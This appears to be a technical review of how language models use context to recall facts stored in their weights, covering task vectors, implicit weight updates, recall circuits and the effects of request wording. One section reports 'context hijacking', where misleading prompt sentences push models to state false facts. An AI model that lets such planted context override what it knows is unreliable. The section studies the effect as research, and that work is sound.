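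Whether task vectors emerged depended heavily on the prompt format. They emerged when the prompt began with a special placeholder token and each input came directly before its output. Yang and colleagues found no sign of them when an extra token, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, separated the input from the output. They suspect that language models use the arrow because the models have already learned a meaning for it. Deeper models tended to have less distinct vectors, perhaps because they spread the information across layers. Adding a training objective that rewarded usable task vectors made the vectors much stronger, so ordinary training evidently doesn't ensure that a model stores the task in one place.

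In language models, the signal is also tied to particular positions. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that task vectors and function vectors tend to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. In its tests on Gemma 3 models, function vectors never got the model to perform the task without examples.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose that a task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example can convey only a rank-one map, a matrix $W = uv^\top$ whose outputs are all multiples of one vector $u$. Such a map can swap two different vectors $x$ and $y$ only if $y = -x$. If $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$, both vectors are multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying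 the map twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is either $1$ or $-1$.

This predicts that task vectors will fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" but "B" to "b". Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on LLaMA-7B, with ten examples per prompt.

| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, task vector |
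|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |

On the letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter but not the right case. Antonyms were an exception, with scores of 83% for examples and 73% for the vector, which fits the situation where $y$ is $-x$.

The idea that a task vector helps about as much as one example also fits factual questions fairly well. On knowledge tasks, LLaMA-13B scored 6.9% with no help, 68.8% with a task vector and 69.5% with one real example. Three real examples raised the score to 86.2%, so one vector loses some of what a longer prompt provides. But the vector clearly beat a single example on algorithmic, translation and grammar tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

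### Context as a change to the MLP weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the shift as a temporary change to the weights of the MLP layer that comes after attention. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the question's last token without the context, and let $a'$ be its output with the context. The difference $a' - a$ combines the shifts in all the heads. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. The smallest change to $W$ that would produce the same result without the context is

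$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

where "smallest" refers to the sum of the squared entries. Applying the changed matrix to the old input confirms this:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a'-a)\frac{a^\top a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = Wa'.$$

In the earlier numerical example, the context changed an attention output from 1 to 3. If the MLP then multiplied this number by a weight of 5, removing the context and raising the weight to 15 would give the same result, since 15 × 1 = 5 × 3. When the attention output is a vector, the weight change $\Delta W$ is a rank-one matrix, and adding it doesn't change the MLP's response to any input perpendicular to $a$.

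The formula needs few assumptions. The old output $a$ must not be zero, and the basic version leaves out the residual stream. When the residual stream is included, the context also adds a vector to the block's output. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, to later layers and to blocks with layer normalization, a standard rescaling step. Its theorem covers the generation of one token, not a whole answer.

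Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs agreed to within about one part in a million, which mainly confirms the algebra. They also compared the implied weight changes with those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. Both sets of changes reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence of learning, but only for a model trained on regression. Innocenti and Achour also tested regression models and left language models to future work.

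The formula closely resembles methods for editing facts in a language model, which also add a rank-one matrix to MLP weights. Dherin and colleagues suggest that both rely on the same mechanism. This may be right, but $\Delta W$ is only a way of describing the context's effect. The model never computes it, and the context doesn't write facts into the model. $\Delta W$ also differs for each query token, so in general no single edit reproduces the context's effect exactly.

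The formula, like the identity for attention outputs, holds for any context, including filler, and for any weights, including random ones. Dherin and colleagues also describe how $\Delta W$ grows with more context as a series of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes fits this description, given a suitable error function. We would need to know that the change improves the model's performance on some task to call it learning.

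### Context as evidence about the task

A fourth account treats the prompt as evidence. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from a model that has trained on sequences from many different tasks. To predict well, it has to infer from the text so far which task it is facing. An ideal predictor averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighted by how probable each task is:

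$$P(\text{next}\mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\text{next}\mid \text{context},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid\text{context}).$$

Context changes the probabilities of the tasks, while the training distribution determines which tasks are available.

The researchers tested this with coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal predictions. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM (an older type of sequence model) on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with its own fixed chance of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

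Suppose we want such a model to predict as if a coin lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips brings the prediction to 21/102, or about 20.6%, and a longer prompt would get closer. This works because the training data included such coins. Genewein and colleagues allowed only six positions for the prompt. The best sequence of six ordinary flips fell short of ideal performance, but six trained vectors achieved it in both networks.

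Now suppose that each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. An ideal predictor starts at 50% and soon identifies the coin. After ten heads in a row, it predicts heads with a probability just under 80%. The pretrained model with no prompt would ideally predict 11/12, or about 92%, which is too high because the model still allows for coins that nearly always land heads. With a prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails, the model starts at 50%, but its prediction after ten more heads is too low, at only 61/112, or about 54%.

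No prompt made of flips can solve the two-coin task. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability that the model assigns to a coin with heads probability $p$ is proportional to $p^h(1-p)^t$. This curve never has more than one peak, but the task requires peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 with nothing between them. The proof doesn't cover trained vectors, which aren't flips, but in the experiments prompts of 6 and 25 trained vectors also fell short of ideal performance. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded. So a prompt can fail even when the training data covered both coins, because it can narrow the model's probability distribution over coins but can't give it an arbitrary shape. Genewein and colleagues also expect prompts to fail on tasks that require behavior unlike anything in training, citing Petrov and colleagues' results in support.

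This theory describes an ideal predictor, and real networks can depart from it. Trained vectors made an untrained transformer predict coin flips fairly well, although it had no learned prior about coins to update. Retrieved posts are ordinary text, so the theory should fit them better than it fits trained vectors. Extending the theory from coin flips to a language model, whose "tasks" nobody has listed, is still a large step.

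### What this means for a fine-tuned fact

If a model fits a new function to the examples in its prompt, it doesn't need a stored fact. When a thread names a San Mateo gardener, the model can read the answer there, whether or not it learned the name in fine-tuning. But if the thread names only gardeners in other towns, the model can't infer the missing name by fitting a function, because no rule connects it to the others.

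Learning from the context and recalling a stored fact can overlap, however, because the function learned from the context may use features that the weights supply. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an MLP followed by attention can fit a linear model, $W m(x)$, that takes the MLP's outputs $m(x)$ as its inputs instead of the raw inputs $x$. If $m(x)$ for a country already encodes its capital, a few examples about other countries could teach the model to extract the capital from $m(x)$. The model would then be learning from the examples and recalling a stored fact at the same time.

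Accounts based on selection more directly allow for context to bring out facts learned in fine-tuning. Suppose a fine-tuned model would name the right gardener 60% of the time if it interpreted the question as a request for local names, and 1% of the time if it interpreted it as a request for general advice. If it gives the first interpretation a probability of 30%, it names the gardener 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 1% = 18.7% of the time. A thread that raises the probability of the first interpretation to 90% without revealing the name would increase how often the model names the gardener to 54.1%.

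In this example, context can't raise the chance of the right name above 60%, because it helps the model choose a reading of the question but doesn't make the fact easier to recall under that reading. If the model couldn't produce a fact under any reading, context wouldn't help. Context may also add little after fine-tuning like Nextdoor's, which trained the model on ten phrasings of each question. If the model already gives the right reading a probability of 95%, raising that to 99% only increases the chance of the right name from about 57% to 59%. Context should therefore help most when a request is worded differently from the training questions.

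Selection by task also doesn't require the posts to be about the right town. If the posts only indicate that the model should name local businesses, the control thread about plumbers in another state should help about as much. $S$ would then be close to zero even though the model was stating a fact from its weights. A positive $S$ would require related posts to do something more specific, such as helping the model retrieve what it has stored about San Mateo gardeners.

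## How can a changed attention output retrieve a fact stored in the weights?

A model recalls a fact when its internal vectors match the pattern that the weights associate with that fact. Attention can add a missing part of that pattern to the vectors, so context can help the model recall an answer that the context doesn't contain. Researchers have proved this for very small transformers and observed something similar in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In both cases, though, the facts were in the weights before the fine-tuning or the test began.

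### How a model recalls a fact

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and the next word should be the answer, "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced prompts like this through GPT-2 and GPT-J and described three steps in recalling the answer.

First, the early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. The researchers converted this vector into a ranking of words with the calculation that normally turns a model's final vector into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off early MLP layers reduced the share of top words related to the subject by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

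Next, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, but this effect occurred in later layers, so information about the relation arrives first.

Finally, attention heads at the last position extract the answer from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than pass along the vector's most prominent word. In 30.2% of these extractions, a head's matrices linked the subject to the answer. An attention output can therefore contain knowledge from the weights as well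 as information from the prompt.

Later studies found a less orderly process. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of several things associated with it, including Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of words that fit the relation. Italy scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Some subject heads also raise the scores of words that don't fit the relation. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the score of "basketball". If recall is a sum like this, a modest contribution from context could change which word scores highest.

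It is also hard to say where a fact is stored. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B could give the answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For about 80% of facts, they found a second set of layers that worked, but they couldn't tell whether the models use these backups in ordinary runs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention layers contributed more to recall than MLP layers in Qwen-based models, while GPT and Llama models fit the older account, in which MLP layers contribute more. One of their tests didn't show this difference, which they attribute to the test not fully suppressing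 attention.

In an ordinary language model, a token can attend only to what comes before it, so the model enriches "Beats Music" without using the words "is owned by" that follow. Diffusion language models don't have this restriction. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), attention in the first layer of LLaDA-8B merged the wording of the relation into the subject before the MLP layers processed it. Retrieved posts come before the question, so an ordinary model can similarly use them when it enriches the subject. They could affect what it recalls about San Mateo, as well as how it uses that information at the last position.

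### A toy memory

A small example shows how attention could change which fact is retrieved. Three vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other, represent France, "capital" and "currency". The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is 0. A memory stores two facts, each as a key and a value. It outputs the value whose key has the highest dot product with the incoming vector.

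| Stored key | Value | Score for France | Score for France + ½ capital | Score for France + ½ currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France + capital | Paris | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| France + currency | euro | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

With only France in the query, the two facts tie. Now suppose the prompt is "Italy → Rome, Japan → Tokyo, France →", and attention to the examples adds half of the capital vector. The score for Paris becomes

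$$(\text{France} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{capital})\cdot(\text{France} + \text{capital}) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5,$$

while the score for the euro stays at 1. The memory returns Paris, although the prompt doesn't mention it. Examples about currencies, such as "Japan → yen, India → rupee", would bring out the euro instead.

The capital vector has the same role here as Todd and colleagues' function vectors. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result, in which researchers separated information about the relation from information about the subject at the last token and transplanted the relation information into another prompt.

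Too much context can cause a different error. Add a third fact to the memory, with the key Germany + capital and the value Berlin. Suppose a single head supplies both the subject and the relation, so that its output is $(1-\lambda)\,\text{France} + \lambda\,\text{capital}$, where λ is the context weight. The scores are then

$$\text{Paris}: 1, \qquad \text{euro}: 1-\lambda, \qquad \text{Berlin}: \lambda .$$

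Paris ties with the euro at λ = 0 and with Berlin at λ = 1, where the head's output no longer contains information about France. Paris has its largest lead over both at λ = ½. If the residual stream already contains the France vector at full strength, Paris scores 1 more than Berlin at every λ.

Context matters less when the question is clear. If someone asks for the capital of France, the query already contains both parts of the key, so Paris scores 2 and the euro scores 1. Adding more of the capital vector widens that lead. If the memory had never stored the capital of France, adding half of the capital vector to a query containing only France would still leave the euro first, with a score of 1 to Berlin's 0.5. The memory would give a wrong answer, because context only strengthens matches with facts that are already stored.

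### A year selects among stored facts

Real models do something similar when a question depends on a date. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. The prompt contains neither answer, so the model has to use the year to choose between facts in its weights.

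The researchers took the part of the attention output at the last position that came from the year, which is the context's contribution, $\lambda c$, to each head's average. They calculated how this part differed between the desired year and the other year, and added the difference to the run with the other year, without changing the prompt. This moved the gap between the two answers' scores 37% to 49% of the way to its value in the prompt with the desired year, depending on the model.

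When the experiment was repeated, freezing the MLP outputs at the last position reduced the effect to 1% or less. This is good evidence of retrieval rather than copying. If attention had just carried a club's name to the last position, the name's score should have risen even with those outputs frozen. Instead, the MLP layers had to turn information about the year into a preference for a club.

The year also affects the answer by changing the vector at the subject's last token. When Niwa and colleagues moved the vector at Ronaldo's last token from the 2010 prompt to the 2020 prompt, the score for Real Madrid rose and the score for Juventus fell. Scores for answers that were correct in other years changed little. An average shift for the year, calculated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year had therefore changed what the vector contained about Ronaldo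 in particular, beyond adding a general signal for "2010".

Both routes contributed in most cases, and their effects were roughly additive. Answers to questions about political offices depended more on the route through the subject, while answers about sports teams depended more on the direct route. This suggests that retrieved text could help the model recall different kinds of facts at different points in the network.

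These are the closest results in real models to the toy memory, but they concern facts from pretraining. The researchers kept only cases in which the model already answered correctly for at least two years whose answers differ. The year is also part of the question, whereas a retrieved thread usually accompanies a question that is already complete. The experiment therefore shows that context can select among facts a model can already state, but it doesn't test whether context can help a model recall a fact it would otherwise miss.

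### The theory of in-context factual recall

Huang and Nichani studied a harder case, in which the prompt never names the relation. In their example, Jack was born in Boston, Alice in New York and Bob in Chicago. Jack worked in New York, Alice in Boston and Bob in San Francisco. Given "Jack, Boston, Alice, New York, Bob", a model should infer that the relation is birthplace and answer "Chicago", which isn't in the prompt. If Boston and New York are swapped, the relation is workplace and the answer is "San Francisco", which isn't in the prompt either.

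#### The memory and the attention layer

The researchers built the MLP memory by hand before fine-tuning. Given any two parts of a stored triplet, it returns the third. For example, Jack and Boston give "born in", and Bob and "born in" give Chicago. Each neuron takes the dot product of the input with a stored pair and squares it. The neuron contributes 4 if both parts match, because the dot product is 2, and 1 if only one part matches.

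A single attention head comes before the memory. It averages the vectors of the prompt's tokens and adds the result to the vector of the last token, a marker that ends the sequence. Let $v_1$ to $v_5$ be the attention weights on Jack, Boston, Alice, New York and Bob. The memory then gives the two relations these scores:

$$\text{born in}: (v_1+v_2)^2 + (v_3+v_4)^2 + v_5^2,$$

$$\text{worked in}: (v_1+v_4)^2 + (v_2+v_3)^2 + v_5^2 .$$

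The first score groups each person with the city next to them, and the second groups them the other way round. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$2(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4).$$

If the head gives the first four tokens equal weight, the difference is zero. The average then contains both people and both cities but doesn't indicate which city goes with which person. If the weights are 0.4 each on Jack and Boston and 0.1 each on Alice and New York, "born in" scores 0.68 and "worked in" scores 0.5. The head can distinguish the relations by attending equally to the two tokens within each pair and more to one pair than the other. Either pair can get more attention. Huang and Nichani call this pattern pairwise attention.

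They proved that fine-tuning reaches this pattern when there are three subjects, three answers and all six possible relations between them. Training first moves attention away from Bob, which lowers the scores of relations that would assign Boston or New York to him. The correct relation and its mirror image then tie, until a small random change to the weights breaks the tie. Further training increases the difference between the pairs. With more subjects, the proof doesn't require training to reach the exact pattern, but the model still attends more to one pair.

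#### Retrieving the answer

Once the model has identified the relation, it adds "born in" to the sequence and runs again. Attention now picks out Bob, and the residual stream supplies "born in". Together they match the key for Chicago, just as France and "capital" matched the key for Paris.

The model needs both steps. In the three-subject case, a model that has to answer immediately is provably right at most a third of the time, because all three answers always get the same score. One attention layer and one MLP layer can identify the relation or use it, but not both in a single pass. A deeper model could presumably do one after the other in different layers, though the theorem doesn't cover that.

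#### How many examples it takes

Let $n$ be the number of subjects, which is also the number of answers. By the theorem, fine-tuning achieves at least 99% accuracy with high probability, using a number of examples that grows only as a power of $\log n$. If the power were 3, going from a thousand subjects to a million would require 8 times as many examples, because $\log n$ doubles.

The model needs so few examples because it has very little to learn. The theorem keeps the memory frozen and allows fine-tuning to change only 13 numbers, which set how much attention goes to each position in the first step (six numbers) and the second (seven). These numbers contain nothing about Jack, Boston or any other particular fact.

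In the experiments, eight training sequences were often enough to identify the relation with high accuracy, and the second step was always perfect. The researchers also replaced the hand-built memory with an MLP that had learned the facts in pretraining, and let fine-tuning change the whole attention layer. The pairwise pattern still appeared with 64 relations and two examples per prompt, and with 512 relations and three examples per prompt. These tests used only eight subjects, but they show that the pattern doesn't depend on the hand-built memory.

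This is encouraging for the idea that context can retrieve a stored fact. But in the theorem, fine-tuning only teaches the model to use the context. Nextdoor's fine-tuning also had to teach the facts, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that to take few examples. Training the model to answer from Nextdoor posts probably taught it more about copying than about recall, since the posts contained the answers.

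### Context may not work without the right training

A model can fail to retrieve a fact that is stored in its weights. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer trained on artificial descriptions of 256 subjects. The model learned to give the subjects' attributes in the format of those descriptions, but its accuracy was close to zero when the prompt contained only pairs, in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". Fine-tuning it on such pairs for half of the subjects made it succeed on the other half too.

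Until then, examples in the prompt couldn't bring out facts that the model had already learned, which is evidence against the idea that any helpful context will automatically bring out what a model knows. Large language models are less limited, since Hendel and colleagues found that examples could lead them to recall capitals without such fine-tuning. But those models' pretraining included many kinds of lists and pairs. A fact that a model has learned only from a narrow set of questions may be more like the facts in the artificial case.

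The same work shows how attention could retrieve a fact without an MLP memory. One head infers the attribute type from the examples and adds 1 to the score of every country. Another attends to "Parthenon" and subtracts 1 from the score of every attribute that doesn't belong to it.

| Possible answer | From the examples | From "Parthenon" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
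| Year the Parthenon was built | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year the Colosseum was built | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Greece is the only answer that fits both the type and the subject. This resembles the additive process that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. In both cases, the context doesn't need to contain any information about the Parthenon.

A third theory needs no separate lookup. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, study a transformer that adds a task vector to the subject's vector to get approximately the answer's vector. If the examples in the prompt indicate national symbols, "China" leads to "panda", and if they indicate national flowers, it leads to "peony". The link between China and the panda is in a component that their word vectors share.

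Bu and colleagues proved that training on question-and-answer sentences teaches their model to find the task vector, even when the later prompt contains only pairs of words. Training on word pairs alone makes it memorize details of the words instead. Nextdoor also trained on questions and answers, so this result mildly supports its approach. But the proof assumes that the vectors for different concepts are at right angles, and Bu and colleagues don't claim that it explains recall of complex facts or answers longer than one token.

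### When context brings out the wrong fact

If recall depends on matching, misleading context should be able to cause a wrong match. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls this context hijacking. GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". But if the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", the model answers "Chicago".

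The researchers tested this on 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true and a false answer. They put "Do not think of" and the false answer in front of each prompt, and counted how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The added sentence made this much more common, and repeating it increased the effect. The models were GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and versions of Gemma, all old or small by current standards. The version of Gemma trained to follow instructions handled "not" somewhat better, so stronger models may be less affected by these particular sentences.

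Most of these cases could be copying, since the false answer is in the prompt. But Jiang and colleagues also found that mentioning a related word, such as "France", could push a model toward the false answer "French". The context had made a stored association more active without stating the answer, which is also how surfacing a correct fact is supposed to work.

One proposed explanation uses a task called latent concept association. Each word is a string of binary digits, and each digit represents a hidden concept, such as whether the word refers to something French. The model is given words that share most of their digits with the answer and must predict the answer. In the version without noise, the answer never appears in the context, so the model can't solve the task by copying.

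Suppose the answer is 000 and the context consists of 001, 010 and 100. The first clue differs by one digit from 000, 011 and 101, so any of the three could be the answer. The second clue rules out 101 and the third rules out 011, leaving only 000.

Jiang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve this task as accurately as desired if the context is long enough. In their construction, attention averages the context words, and the memory is stored in the value matrix, which computes the value vectors. This matrix scores each possible answer by the share of context words that differ from it by one digit. In the example, 000 scores 1 and 011 scores 2/3. Without this matrix, the model would favor the context words, 001, 010 and 100, and never output 000.

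If we replace the clue 100 with 111, all three clues are one digit away from 011, so 011 scores 1 and 000 drops to 2/3. The output changes to 011, which still appears nowhere in the context. The memory works as before, but the new clues make it retrieve a different answer.

When Jiang and colleagues trained such transformers, they could replace the learned value matrix with the one from their construction without losing much accuracy. This supports the theory for the artificial task. They describe the theory as only a partial explanation of hijacking in language models, which also have to handle word order and grammar. Language models also have heads that favor the context over stored knowledge, or the reverse, which the theory doesn't include.

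This suggests that related posts could help or hurt the model's answer to the San Mateo question. A thread about gardeners in neighboring towns might strengthen the names the model learned for San Mateo, but it might just as well strengthen the names it learned for those towns, especially if the model stores both sets of names under similar patterns.

### What these models assume

Surfacing is possible in principle. An attention output can provide the missing part of a match, and a memory in the MLP layers or in attention itself can then return an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. The proofs and experiments depend on several conditions:

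- **The weights already hold the fact in a form that the model can retrieve.** Huang and Nichani's memory is correct for every triplet, and Niwa and colleagues tested only facts that their models could already state.
- **The question leaves something open that the context can settle**, such as the relation or the year.
- **The model can turn the context into the right signal.** Small transformers needed fine-tuning for this, even when they had learned the facts.
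- **The signal matches the right fact better than its competitors.** Vectors at right angles guarantee this in the toy memory, but similar businesses in neighboring towns probably have overlapping representations.
- **The signal arrives before the model has finished retrieving, and doesn't crowd out the subject.** Placing posts before the question helps with the timing, but a long thread could still take too much attention away from "San Mateo".
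- **The answer is short.** Most of this work deals with single-token answers or looks only at the first token, while the name of a business may take several.

The first condition is the least safe to assume at Nextdoor, because a fine-tuned fact may have a key that matches only the wording used in training. In that case, even the right topic and town might not be enough to retrieve it.

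## Why can a fine-tuned fact be stored and still not be produced?

A model can store a fine-tuned fact and still not produce it because the question creates different conditions from those in which the model learned the fact. The most detailed evidence comes from Jang and colleagues' experiments with invented capitals, in which changing the last few words of a request could take recall from almost perfect to none. It is still unclear whether relevant posts could make up for an unfamiliar wording.

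### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the name 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name. Models easily reverse a fact when the statement is in the prompt, so reversal itself isn't the difficulty. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by also training on reversed text that kept names whole.

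A model can still use a fact in reverse if the prompt lists the answer among several options. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on the same kind of facts. On facts learned with the name first, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% when an open question asked for the name, and 65% to 78% when they chose from four names, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers also had some of the models write a relevant fact before choosing, and the models usually began with a name. The options may have helped by letting the model start from each name and recall its description, the direction it had learned.

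This explanation fits the results for facts trained with the description first. The models scored 85% to 94% on open questions about these facts, but did about as well as guessing when choosing among four names.

Names in a retrieved thread could also act as options, and the model could use its weights to pick the right ones. This would be more than copying, but it would fail a strict test of surfacing because the prompt contains the answer. However, Nextdoor's training questions described the service and the town before the answer named the businesses, and options didn't help Lin and colleagues' models when the training data used that order.

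Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar gap between memorizing a text and answering questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person memorized the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Models trained on five per person, with varied wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly.

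To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read facts from the models' internal vectors. In models trained on single biographies, the classifier could identify a person's employer only just before the text named it, while in models trained on varied biographies it could do so as soon as the text had given the person's name. The models trained on single biographies had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person, and a question that gives only the name doesn't supply those details.

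Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also helped. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person.

### Separating the fact from the request

A model that fails to produce a fact under a new wording may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not have learned to retrieve facts through that wording. To separate these explanations, Jang and colleagues trained models in two stages. In the first stage, two copies of Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, learned 1,000 invented capitals. One copy was trained only on statements of the form "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms: the statement, the entry "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction to name the capital.

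In stage two, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Any difference in how they later recalled these capitals must therefore come from stage one, which contained none of them. The table shows the share of 300 new capitals that each model produced, averaged over eight training runs.

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
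|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The statement-only model had learned the facts as well as the other model. Both completed the training sentence almost perfectly, with no detectable difference in the probability they gave the right answer there. Training the statement-only model four times as long in stage two left its recall through the list entry at zero.

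The five-form model's gain from stage one didn't depend on learning about particular countries, or on the examples being true. After stage-one training on *wrong* capitals in the "Capital of A: B." form, a model recalled 63.9% of the new capitals through the list entry, compared with 90.0% after training on currencies.

Jang and colleagues also wrote just 5% of the new facts in all five forms and left the others as statements. Recall of the others through the list entry rose from zero to 38.1%. When the same share of facts had paraphrased statements instead, recall rose only to 0.3%.

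However, the transfer was fairly narrow. The list entry in the test differs from one of the stage-one forms by little more than a hyphen. "X's capital is" and "X capital:" share no two consecutive tokens with any stage-one form, and recall with those wordings stayed low. Nextdoor's ten phrasings of each question are therefore useful practice, but they don't guarantee recall for every wording a resident might use.

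### The state just before the answer

To find the cause inside the model, the researchers then examined the context state, the hidden state at the last position before the answer. In the statement-only model, they used activation patching to replace the list entry's context state in an early layer with the one from "The capital of X is". This raised recall from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse patch lowered recall on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%.

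Patching restored answers even when the patched state couldn't have supplied the right capital, so the capital must have come from the model's weights. A state from a request about a different country restored 95.1% of the answers, and one from a request about a currency restored 94.6%. Random vectors of the same size restored nothing, and neither did patching the country's last token. The information about the country was evidently usable already, and the failure occurred at the position where the model had to retrieve the answer.

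Much of the effect came from a single direction. Jang and colleagues subtracted the context state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is". Adding this difference to the context state of the failing list entry raised recall from 0% to 92.1%. The difference contains nothing about capitals, so, like a task vector, it changes how the model uses its knowledge without supplying the fact.

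The toy memory from earlier can show how this might work. Suppose it also has vectors for "statement" and "colon", and training on statements stores Paris under the key France + capital + statement. Suppose the model also tends to continue in some other way after a colon, and this tendency is stored under the key 2.5 × colon.

| Query | Score for Paris | Score for the other continuation |
|---|---|---|
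| France + capital + statement | 3 | 0 |
| France + capital + colon | 2 | 2.5 |
| France + capital + colon + (statement − colon) | 3 | 0 |

The list entry matches the country and the relation, but the habit still outweighs it. Adding the direction "statement minus colon" fixes this for every capital, so the direction doesn't have to contain any information about France. Text that strengthened "capital" by more than half a unit would also make Paris the output, even with the colon still there. So in this example, relevant context could make up for unfamiliar wording.

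In the earliest layer, patching the context state is the same as replacing the final colon with "is". By layer 6, the effect also depends on the rest of the request, which the model has combined with the final word. At that layer, a state from "The weather today is" restored only 1.8% of the answers, while states from requests about other countries or relations still restored at least 70%.

#### A weaker effect in a stronger model

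Qwen2.5-1.5B depended less on the wording. After statement-only training in both stages, it already recalled 60.3% of the new capitals through the list entry, and adding its own version of the direction raised this to 99.3%. The reverse patch lowered recall through the statement from 99.9% to 55.0%. With the direction removed, the full difference between the two context states still brought recall to 94.4% in Qwen, compared with 1.0% in Pythia-410M, so Qwen evidently had other ways to support recall through the list entry.

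Size doesn't fully explain this, since Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B recalled only 4.8% and 4.0% through the list entry after the same training. Jang and colleagues suggest that what a model already knows about a request form matters, and that larger or instruction-tuned models may behave differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo had seen many kinds of questions before Nextdoor fine-tuned it, so we shouldn't expect it to fail as completely as Pythia-410M did.

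#### Changing the state while the model learns

The context state also matters during learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained the statement-only model on the usual statements about new capitals while adding a vector to its context state at the position before each answer. The vector moved the state toward the one produced by a list entry, a key-value entry or a question. They calculated these vectors from other facts, and sometimes added none so that the model also trained with its ordinary state.

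They then tested the model without any intervention. When prompted with "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to make the vectors, its recall was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training. Shifts of the same size in random directions raised it only to 10.0%, so the direction mattered. Recall with the training statement stayed at 99.5%.

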